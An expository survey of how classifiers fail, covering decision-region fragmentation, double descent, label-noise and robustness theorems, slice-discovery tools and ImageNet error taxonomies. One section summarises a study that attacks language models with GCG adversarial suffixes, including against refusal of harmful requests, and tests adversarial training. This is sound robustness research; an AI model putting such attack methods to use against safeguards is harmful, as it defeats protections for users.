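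Mouton and colleagues took all three images in each triplet from one class, which makes the region count easier to interpret as a count of errors. A blend of three cars looks more like a car than like anything else, so a patch labelled "frog" on that plane is probably a mistake. They also measured how much of each plane had a label that none of the three images has. They tested both measures on a benchmark where the task is to rank trained networks by how much worse they do on new images than on their training images. On the benchmark's held-out tasks, the area measure had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the true ranking and the region count had 0.54, so the total area of the errors was somewhat more informative than the number of regions.

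### Why the peak is in the middle

In many experiments, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, on the grounds that a model that is too flexible starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. The error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, and the fragmentation peak comes at about the same size.

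A small linear example shows why a model does worst when it has just enough weights to fit its training data. Suppose the only training example has a label that is wrong by 1, and its features are random numbers of typical size 1. A model with one weight can fit the wrong label only by changing that weight by 1/x, where x is the feature. If x is 0.1, the weight changes by 10, and so does the prediction for a typical new input. A model with 100 weights can fit the example in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, as Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) note in their survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* That solution spreads the correction over all the weights, so a typical new prediction changes by only about 0.1.

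Neural networks aren't linear, but two experiments suggest something similar happens in them. Somepalli and colleagues trained networks of the same width from different random starting points and compared how they labeled the same planes. The networks agreed well when they were very narrow or very wide, and much less near k = 10. Many of the extra regions at the peak therefore depend on the random starting point.

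If so, averaging many networks should remove the peak. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20% of the labels randomised. They found a peak in the loss of individual networks but no pronounced peak in the loss of an averaged ensemble. When they randomised every label, the best possible prediction was a 10% probability for each of the ten classes. At a width near the threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.66, while the ensemble's loss was 2.30, the same as a uniform guess. However, they trained the ensemble's members with a different, noisier method, so averaging was not the only change. Cheng and Spiegel write that nobody fully understands why double descent happens in general.

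Researchers also dispute what the horizontal axis of a double descent plot measures. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-examined the decision tree, boosting and linear regression results in the paper that made double descent famous. In each case, something else about the model or its training changed exactly at the threshold, and this change caused the second descent. So "more parameters" may not mean the same thing on both sides of a peak.

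Agreement between training runs matters as much as the number of regions when describing failures. Near the threshold, an accurate description of where one network fails would be partly wrong about another network trained the same way. Two ordinary ResNet-18s trained on correct labels agreed on about 84% of the points on the planes, so a description of one would mostly apply to the other.

### What a flat slice can miss

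Counting regions on a plane can exaggerate how broken up they are. A cut through both arms of a U-shaped pipe shows two separate rings, although the pipe is in one piece. Swaminathan and Akgün's loop-filling experiments found no sign of separate pieces or holes in the full image space, at least for the class regions they sampled.

Their method also gives a rough measure of how wrinkled a region is, because a surface inside a wrinkled region needs more small patches. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops they tried in trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had adjusted the outputs of the random networks, which otherwise give almost every image the same label. Among their six ImageNet networks, the three more recent designs needed about a fifth as many patches as the three older ones. But each network had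 its own set of loops, so Swaminathan and Akgün don't treat this as a controlled comparison of designs.

The fragmentation score is therefore probably better evidence of how wrinkled the regions are than of how many pieces they form. This distinction matters less for describing the regions, because a single region with a thousand folds can take as long to describe as a thousand separate ones.

### An error near every wrong label

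So far growth seems to help, at least past the peak, but a network that fits its training data exactly also reproduces the mistakes in it. If someone labelled a picture of a dog "cat", the network classifies that picture as a cat, and usually the small region around it too. A wider network makes the same error as long as it still fits the label.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved how far this can go. Let Aₙ be the set of inputs on which a classifier trained on n examples disagrees with the best possible classifier. They consider methods that fit every training label and still approach the best possible classifier as n grows, so the probability that a random input falls in Aₙ shrinks to zero. Nevertheless, for any distance ε > 0 and any probability δ < 1, there is a number N such that whenever n ≥ N, with probability at least δ,

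every input is within 2ε of Aₙ.

The errors become negligible in total, yet come arbitrarily close to every input. The proof covers the input space with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each ball has some chance of receiving a mislabelled training example, so with enough data every ball contains one. Any input shares a ball with such an example and is therefore within 2ε of an error.

Many errors can together fill almost no volume. Suppose a triangle, or its d-dimensional equivalent, has a training example at each corner, and one of them is mislabeled. A classifier that interpolates linearly between the corners is wrong only where the mislabeled corner has more than half the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the whole shape, so it fills 1/2ᵈ of the volume. In 10 dimensions, that is less than a thousandth, whereas a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example would be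 wrong on roughly a tenth.

The theorem assumes two classes, a bounded space in which inputs can occur everywhere, and some chance of a wrong label at every point. Belkin and colleagues prove that certain weighted nearest-neighbour rules meet its conditions, but they do not prove this for neural networks. Still, fitting noisy labels may explain why training would produce a classifier with errors arbitrarily close to every input, a question Tanay and Griffin raise.

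The theorem and the fragmentation results are compatible because the theorem lets the amount of data grow, while the fragmentation experiments hold the data fixed and widen the network. Somepalli and colleagues also looked at the mislabelled images. At k = 10, these images lay just inside the edge of a region with their wrong label. At k = 64, they were in the middle of smooth regions of their own. The typical distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region, measured in random directions, kept increasing with width while the error on new images fell. Widening the network removed unnecessary error regions and enlarged the ones needed to fit the wrong labels.

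Someone who had corrected the training labels could describe the remaining regions with a short rule, "close to a training image whose label was wrong". A plain list of the wrong labels is much longer, at about 36,000 bits if 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. A user of the finished network who has never seen the training data can't check whether an image fits that rule.

### How much data makes errors unavoidable?

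Belkin and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some N exists without giving its size. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, put a number on it. Their *adversarial risk* is the probability that a random input has a point within distance ρ to which the classifier gives a label other than the input's true one. Choose any bounded part C of the input space, and let μ(C) be the probability that an input falls in C. Let N now be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C, and let η be the share of training labels that are wrong, at random. If the number of training examples m satisfies

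m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) × log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

For example, suppose 1,000 balls cover all the inputs, 10% of the labels are wrong and δ is 0.01. About 980,000 training examples are then enough to guarantee that an attacker can succeed on at least a quarter of inputs. The theorem holds for any shape of classifier and any training method, so it still applies to a larger network as long as the network fits every label.

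Real images need far more than 1,000 balls. For MNIST with ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, but earlier experiments found a strong effect of label noise with 50,000. They also show that no theorem this general could do much better. For points on a high-dimensional sphere, they construct a classifier that fits a number of noisy examples exponential in the dimension, yet almost no points are near an error. The harm seen in practice must therefore come partly from how real networks classify points between training examples. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network may fit a wrong label with a region that spreads widely just beside the real images, where an attacker can reach it from many of them.

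The kind of label error also matters. On CIFAR-10, random errors in about 9% of the labels made networks easier to attack, but networks that had fitted human annotators' errors at the same rate were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels. The annotators' mistakes fell more often on unusual pictures, which have few neighbours for an error region to affect. Both fragmentation studies used random label errors, so their peak is probably more pronounced than ordinary labelling mistakes would produce.

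### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

If a network must pass through noisy labels, it can at least do so without sudden jumps. The usual measure of jumpiness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on it in 2021, which *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states as

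Lip(f) ≳ ε √(nd/p),

where n is the number of training examples, d the dimension of the inputs, p the number of parameters, and ε how far the fit goes below the level of the noise. The symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. To keep the Lipschitz constant bounded as the problem grows, p has to be at least of the order of nd. Merely fitting the data takes only about n parameters, so a smooth fit costs d times more.

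CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million, while an ordinary ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the inputs are concentrated roughly like a bell curve, a condition called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* extends the bound to some data with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the class of models.

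A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because multiplying all of the network's scores by 10 makes the constant ten times larger without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore proved a version of the law for the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. A classifier that fits noisy data with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average distance, and a large average distance again requires on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, consistent with the growing margins that Somepalli and colleagues measured.

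The law gives only a necessary condition, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. von Berg and colleagues point out that d may stand for the number of directions in which real images vary. If that number were about 20, Salvatore and colleagues' lower bound for photographs of a single class, nd would be only 1 million. An ordinary ResNet-18 has more parameters than that, yet small deliberate changes to an image easily fool such networks.

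*Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later lower bound that adding parameters can't reduce. It applies to any bounded data and grows as n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is barely above 1, so the bound becomes a serious constraint only when examples vastly outnumber dimensions.

### Does size protect language models?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, ICML 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether larger language models are harder to attack. The study tested two families of models. Pythia comes in ten sizes trained on the same public text, and the tested versions had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and more recent family, and the tested versions had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

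Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for six yes/no tasks. Two were identifying spam emails and positive film reviews, two used people's judgments of how helpful and harmless chatbot replies are, and two were checking whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another. A seventh task, for Qwen2.5 only, was to refuse harmful requests. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the input and repeatedly swaps them, using the model's gradient to choose the swaps. They counted only inputs the model had handled correctly before the attack, so a weak model's everyday mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

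Making a model larger did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but these models had already had safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend.

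The researchers then tried adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

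Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were one half, a defender who used 100 times more computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times more. For a fixed model, then, the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, attacks on a large enough model would eventually need more computation than the defence.

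Success rates measure how easily an attacker can find a failure, but they are weaker evidence of whether the failures share a description than tests on unfamiliar attacks. After training against attacks that put a string at the end of the prompt, the larger Pythia models also resisted most attacks that put it 90% of the way through, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the string at the beginning. The larger models seem to have learned to resist odd text beyond the end of the prompt, but their resistance still depended on its position.

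### From small image networks to current systems

The fragmentation experiments show that adding parameters does not necessarily break a classifier's regions into more pieces, and that the relation between network size and fragmentation can reverse as a network grows. The widest network tested was a standard ResNet-18, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiments varied width while keeping the task and data the same. Developers of language models usually increase the data along with the parameters, and they want new abilities as well as fewer errors on old tasks.

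Researchers also disagree about which side of the threshold language models are on. Von Berg and colleagues place them deep in the regime where a model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Dar and colleagues don't regard large-scale pretraining as a standard case of that regime, because a language model is often trained on each text only once or a few times and need not reach near-zero loss, even if it memorises a good deal. The second view seems the safer basis for prediction here, since the theorems about wrong labels apply only to models that actually fit those labels, not to every model that could. The theorems may be more relevant to later training, where developers sometimes train on a small set of examples several times.

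Other studies of language models also give mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. Howe and colleagues cite one study in which people found larger models harder to attack, and another in which attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour worked better on larger models. They also cite evidence that giving a model more computation when it answers makes it more robust, but this is a different kind of growth from adding parameters.

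The measurement would also need adapting for language models, because there is no text halfway between two prompts in the way that there is an image halfway between two photographs. Researchers could instead draw the plane through a language model's internal representations of three prompts, much as Mouton and colleagues did in the hidden layers of their image networks. In those networks, the peak appeared in every layer, but the counts fell from the first layer to the last, so a count for a language model would depend on which layer the researchers chose.

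## Can software find short rules for where a model fails?

Geometric descriptions of a model's failures refer to pixels and weights. Developers who want a warning they can read use *slice discovery* tools instead, which search the model's errors on a test set for properties that people can name.

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem formally. The program receives a trained classifier and a set of inputs x with their correct labels y. It returns several slicing functions ψ(x, y), each of which equals 1 for the inputs in its slice and 0 for all others. The model underperforms on a slice S if

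accuracy in S < accuracy outside S − ε,

where the user chooses the gap ε. The definition assumes that some true slices exist. The program succeeds if, for every true slice S, at least one of its slicing functions satisfies

P(x is in S | ψ(x, y) = 1) > β

for a chosen threshold β.

The true slices must also be *coherent*, meaning that an expert in the field would recognise what their members share. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because a program could return the set of all errors, on which the model's accuracy is zero. Coherence is hard to put into a formula, and the programs differ mostly in what they use instead.

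### From a cluster to a phrase

Domino, the program that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, works in three steps. It first uses CLIP to convert every image into a point. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog".

Next it sorts the points into clusters. It assumes that the points in each cluster follow a bell curve and that each cluster has its own mix of true labels and predictions. It then looks for the clusters that maximise

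Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the position of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ the jth cluster. The exponent γ sets the balance between the two aims. At γ = 0 the program groups images by appearance alone, and at a high γ it groups images with the same label and the same wrong prediction, however different they look.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages the positions of its images and subtracts the average position of the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. For a cluster of cars photographed at night, the subtraction should remove "car" and leave something close to "night".

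Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks in which they knew the weak slice, usually because they had created it by making a subclass rare in the training data, tying the label to a misleading feature, or mislabelling part of a class. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier programs. On natural images, its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym for 35% of the rare subclasses and 41% of the misleading features. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

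### What makes errors belong together?

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence directly. They link each input to its nearest neighbours and call a slice compact if its members have many links to one another. Their program gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. On tasks from the same benchmark, 47% to 61% of the ten inputs it ranked highest belonged to the true slice, depending on the kind of weakness, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. In a set of celebrity portraits it found blond men, whom a hair-colour classifier had apparently learned to expect to be women. But the user has to fix the size of the slice in advance, so the program returns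 a slice of that size even if the errors have nothing in common.

Two errors can look alike and have different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". Their program, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test input z would change if the model had trained without a particular training example z′:

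I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Each test input has one such number for every training example. InfEmbed compresses these numbers and groups test inputs whose numbers are similar.

One of its slices contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training examples that contributed most to the errors in this slice all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The errors had a common cause, but it would have been hard to identify from the test images alone.

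InfEmbed's 25 weak slices on ImageNet contained 954 of 5,000 test images, and the classifier got 34.9% of those 954 right. The slices therefore held about 620 of its roughly 1,550 errors, or 40%. In a set of news articles, nine slices contained 452 articles, of which the model classified only 3% correctly, so they held over 90% of its 475 errors. But InfEmbed uses the true label to form its groups. One slice consisted of 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news, and any such group has an accuracy of 0% by definition. A user with a new article can't tell whether it belongs to that slice without knowing the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may classify any text containing a country name as world news, which would be a usable rule, but they offer it only as a guess.

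These programs all group the errors first and then describe the groups. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts with the descriptions, partly because those added afterwards can be as odd as "a photo of setup by banana". A language model that can read images proposes attributes such as clothing colour, pose and lighting, then tags every image. HiBug2 checks combinations of tags, skipping those with fewer than 10 images, and reports a combination as an error slice if the model being tested scores at least 0.2 below its overall average. Each reported slice combines three attributes.

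Every slice then has a description from the start, and one can check whether a new image fits it without knowing the right answer. For example, HiBug2 found that an image-and-text model called BLIP tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object, such as a zoo fence, is in the picture. The program can't find a slice if the attribute that defines it is missing from the list.

HiBug2 also produces too many slices to serve as a short description. For a small pose-estimation model, which locates people's joints in pictures, it reported 11,357 error slices from 7,057 images. If there were 40 attributes with three possible tags each, naming one combination of three tags would take 18 bits, and the whole list would take over 200,000 bits. Marking each image as a success or a failure takes at most 7,057 bits. Most of the slices must therefore overlap, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.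 When they trained a classifier further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, it also improved slightly on slices that shared one of those tags.

### Word patterns that shorten the description

PREMISE, the program by Hedderich and colleagues, avoids this redundancy by making each new rule pay for itself in a two-part code. It works on text and treats each question or sentence as a set of words. Suppose a pattern occurs in f of the F inputs that the model got wrong and in s of the S inputs that it got right. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, stating which inputs contain the pattern takes

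log₂ C(F + S, f + s) bits

if one ignores the model's results, and

log₂ C(F, f) + log₂ C(S, s) bits

if one lists the failures and successes separately. The second figure is much lower when the pattern occurs mostly in failures.

This reverses the code in the first section, because the receiver now knows which inputs failed and has to learn the words. A single word saves the same number of bits in either direction, so a word with the same counts as the rule in that section's worked example would again save about 1,100 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to state it.

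PREMISE starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges patterns, each time choosing the change that shortens the total description most. It stops when no change shortens it further. It can also treat related words as alternatives, as in "*what* and one of *color*, *colors* or *colour*".

Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to Visual7W, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures with 54% accuracy. PREMISE extracted 29 patterns of failure from 28,032 questions, while a decision tree produced 4,309 patterns in all. The 29 included "how, many" and patterns about colour, position ("left, to") and reading signs ("what does … say"). Other patterns marked suspicious successes. For example, the system did well on questions about the time on a clock because the expected answer was usually a placeholder for an unknown word.

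In another case study, a program that finds names in text did well on the news articles it was trained for and much worse on a broader collection. PREMISE summarised the errors in 190 patterns. Some reflected problems with the labels more than with the program. For example, a pattern of biblical names came from Bible excerpts in which nobody had labelled any names. Further training on sentences that matched the patterns helped the program more than further training on random sentences, so at least some of the patterns reflected real weaknesses.

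### Does the model fail on the whole group?

Most programs rely on a person to look at a slice and say what its members share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and collected 60 groups of images, 20 each from Domino, PlaneSpot (a similar program) and a baseline that picked errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and, for each group, wrote down where they thought the model underperformed.

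That produced 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues looked for other pictures that fitted each description and found at least 15 for 136 of the descriptions. They called a hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object's whole class.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
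|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The table shows that PlaneSpot's groups looked as coherent as Domino's but led to far fewer correct hypotheses. Across both programs, the number of images that fitted a hypothesis barely predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Three students described each group, but all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the two programs' groups.

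A program that searches for errors can pick out the failures within a group on which the model does no worse than usual. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of photograph. If 400 photographs show snow, it gets about 40 of them wrong. A program that returns 20 of those 40 has found a coherent group with an accuracy of zero, and anyone who looks at it will conclude that the model fails in snow. But the rule "photographs with snow" has a precision of 10%, the same as a rule that covers every photograph.

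One of Yu and colleagues' examples may have this problem. For a model that detects illness in chest X-rays, their program found a slice of ill patients whose images were all frontal views. The model was right on 31.5% of this slice, compared with 45.5% of all ill patients. We would need to measure the model's accuracy on all frontal views to know whether it does worse on them in general.

Finding the whole group is tedious by hand and hard with keywords. In a set of hotel comments, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about a hotel's location. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models instead. The user types a criterion such as "Muslim", the tool turns it into a yes/no question, and a language model answers it for every text in the dataset.

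Researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members they already knew. Its best setup had an average F1 score of 75.9%, where F1 combines the share of the group that the tool found with the share of the items it selected that belonged to the group. It did much worse on rare groups. No setup scored above 33% on comments that mention men, which made up 2.5% of one dataset. The groups it produced were imperfect but still good enough to test hypotheses about toxicity and sentiment classifiers. SemSlicer identified all seven groups on which a classifier did significantly worse, and wrongly flagged one other.

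*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reduces an annotator's work by choosing which errors they should check. On several groups in a toxicity task, the program's accuracy was competitive after using 2% to 10% of the available information about which errors belonged to each group.

### Slices that appear or vanish by accident

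Which slices a program can find depends on its embedding, the way it turns inputs into points. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP with the tested classifier's own internal activations, the share of correct images among Domino's top ten fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The loss was much smaller for errors caused by a misleading feature. This may be because a classifier has to represent a feature it relies on but not a property it ignores. An embedding can also separate images so sharply by an irrelevant property, such as camera angle, that the errors seem to share it.

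Small groups can look like error slices by chance. If a model is wrong on 10% of images, a random group of 10 has a 7% probability of containing three or more errors, which would put its accuracy at least 0.2 below average. For a random group of 100, the probability of a gap that large is less than one in ten million. HiBug2 accepts groups of 10, and 40 attributes with three tags each allow 266,760 combinations of three tags from different attributes. If only 10,000 of these combinations matched 10 images each and were unrelated to the errors, about 700 would still look like error slices.

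*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on audits of language models, warns that a plausible error pattern "is not automatically a reportable finding". It proposes calibrating such audits with decoys, a method also used in protein identification. Auditors add fake candidate patterns that can't be right and count how many the search accepts. If it accepts many decoys, many of the other patterns it accepted are probably false too.

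Shuffling gives a similar check without invented decoys. The researcher keeps the inputs and their tags but reassigns the failure marks at random, preferably within each class, since some classes are harder than others, and then repeats the entire search, including any choice of settings. If the real marks give 500 slices and the shuffled ones give 400 on average, most of the 500 could be accidents. Held-out data can test individual rules, because a slice that appeared by chance in one half of the data should have about average accuracy in the other half. This only works if the researcher uses the description alone to select the new inputs, not the model's results on them.

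PREMISE partly guards against rules that fit by chance. There are more possible rules at longer lengths, but a longer rule also takes more bits to state, so it must save more bits in describing the data to be included. Hedderich and colleagues also discard candidates that fail a standard significance test, though they note that there is no good way to correct the test for the number of patterns tried. They report that some methods that judge rules one at a time find millions of rules in pure noise.

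These checks help rule out false rules, but they don't show how many true ones a program has missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that one true slice may correspond to several discovered ones, or the reverse, so any estimate of the share of true slices found depends on how they are matched. This is why studies usually report precision among the top few images. A program can score high on that measure even if the slices it finds cover few of the model's errors.

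### What happens as models improve?

Real slices are harder to detect when errors are rare. Suppose a model fails on a certain group twice as often as on average, and the test set contains 100 members of the group. If the average error rate is 20%, the group should have about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that is easy to detect. If the average is 1%, the group should have about two errors instead of one, but a group of 100 with the average error rate would have two or more about a quarter of the time. So, as with the two-part code, detecting the same relative weakness takes a much larger test set when errors are rare. Wang and colleagues add that their program can't find a kind of error that doesn't occur in the test set.

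A good search can find a strong enough pattern even when errors are scarce. On artificial data, PREMISE recovered the planted patterns almost perfectly even when one of the two outcomes was rare, while most rival methods did much worse. However, about 90% of each pattern's planted occurrences were in inputs with the same outcome, and real rules are seldom that reliable.

Three studies ran one search on models of different strength.

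| Study | Models, weakest first | Slices or patterns of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pose estimation: tiny, small, medium, large | 11,357; 5,159; 2,259; 2,053 |
| Hedderich and colleagues | Questions about pictures: Visual7W, LXMERT | 29; 41 |
| *FailureAtlas* (2025) | Image generation: SD1.5, SDXL Turbo | 247,430; 439,942 |

The pose-estimation models are the only ones in the table that differ mainly in size, and their slice count falls steadily. But part of that fall may come from the fixed threshold of 0.2. Suppose a slice's shortfall from a perfect score is always twice the average. When the model's average score is 0.7, the slice scores 0.4 and counts as an error slice. When the average rises to 0.9, the slice scores 0.8 and no longer counts, although its shortfall is still twice the average.

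*FailureAtlas* gives the opposite result because its search stops differently. It builds prompts for an image generator by adding one concept at a time, and it stops extending a combination once the generator fails on it. SD1.5 often fails on "screwdriver" alone, so that one word stands for every longer prompt that includes a screwdriver. The stronger SDXL Turbo passes more of the simple prompts, so the search reaches more than twice as many combinations. SDXL Turbo fails on 42% of the combinations reached, compared with 56% for SD1.5. Its failure rate is lower, but it has more failures to list, and they tend to take more words to describe. This is some evidence for fragmentation, although the two generators differ in more than strength.

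The comparison between Visual7W and LXMERT is the hardest to interpret because the two systems answer different sets of questions. LXMERT scores 70%, and its list no longer includes the patterns about colour and position. It still includes counting, along with new patterns such as questions about letters, prices and restaurant names.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models fail in the same places, and this result depends less on the threshold. They compared each pose-estimation model's lowest-scoring tenth of slices and found an average overlap of 73% between models, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. All four sizes had trouble with people who were lying down, wearing black or crossing their legs. A description of where the smallest pose-estimation model does worst would therefore still be mostly right for the largest. For three image classifiers of different designs,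 the average overlap was only 31%.

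## Do more accurate image classifiers leave errors that are easier to explain?

Slice discovery tools report only the groups of errors they can describe, so finding out what share of a model's errors has any explanation requires going through all of them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. The main studies date from 2020 to 2024, and their classifiers predate the current models that answer questions about pictures. The studies are still useful because they compare hundreds or thousands of models on the same images.

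### Reviewing every mistake

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a classifier with 3 billion parameters, made on about 20,000 of these photographs. Many photographs show several things, so the researchers started with labels from an earlier project, in which experts had recorded more than one correct class where necessary. A model's *multi-label accuracy* is the share of images for which its prediction is one of the correct classes. ViT-3B scored 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

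For 221 of these, no earlier model had given the same answer, so all five reviewers judged them and discussed every disagreement. In one photograph, the model had called a plain yellow vehicle a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same type of car and number plate. In total, they judged 298 of the 676 answers to be correct, unclear or the result of a bad label, and sorted the other 378 into four error types.

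| Error type | Example | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the model confuses two similar classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the object has no ImageNet class, and the model picks a similar one | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest something that is not there | A desk with a monitor and mouse labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% |
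| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual example of its class | An odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

The reviewers called a mistake major if it would be obvious to a person who understood the classes, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". About 41% of the 378 mistakes were major. The reviewers then compared ViT-3B with three other strong models and kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four made a major mistake. These images form a small test that future models should be able to pass completely.

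ViT-3B's mistakes fall into four types, but the pairs of classes it confused show no such pattern. Most pairs came up only once or twice, and the most common, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that better data for a few classes would not fix most of the mistakes.

### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned these types into a program and ran it on 962 models. For each error, the program tries the least serious explanation first and stops at the first one that fits:

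1. The classes overlap. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, so it is a correct answer for an African elephant.
2. The model named something else in the picture, such as the barn behind an ox.
3. The predicted class is similar to a correct one. Peychev and colleagues made 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse.
4. The object has no ImageNet class. The program checks whether any of the ten most similar training images belongs to the same group as the prediction. If so, it asks CLIP to choose the best name for the object from a list and accepts this explanation if that name is not an ImageNet class.
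5. The image is on the expert panel's list of non-prototypical examples.
6. The predicted class and a correct class form one of 1,019 pairs that appear together in other photographs.

The first two steps remove answers that were right after all. An error counts as an unexplained failure if none of the other four steps explains it.

The unexplained share of errors fell as multi-label accuracy rose. For organisms, it fell at a roughly steady rate. For artefacts (human-made objects), it fell more slowly until accuracy reached about 93%, and then about three times as fast. For the best models, the program explained up to 85% of the errors.

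Among 107 modern models with at least 92% accuracy, larger models tended to be more accurate, but equally accurate models had similar unexplained shares whatever their size. Training on more images lowered the unexplained share somewhat, even at the same accuracy.

Peychev and colleagues checked the program against the expert panel on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. The program left 62 unexplained, although the panel had classified them all. It gave the same type as the panel for 73% of the other 316. This is only slightly more than the 69% that a program would match by always answering "fine-grained", the panel's type for 217 of them. The panel attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlations, but the program gave only 7 of these the same type. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 mistakes that the program and the panel had explained differently, and thought the panel's type was clearly better for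 only 32. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the types overlap.

### Explaining an error is not predicting it

When a more accurate model is wrong, its answer is usually closer to the truth. The falling share of unexplained errors shows this more directly than it shows that better models' failures are easier to describe. The largest of the 161 groups has 31 classes, so a wrong answer chosen at random would land in the right group at most about 3% of the time. But in some models, confusions within a group account for 88% of the errors on organisms.

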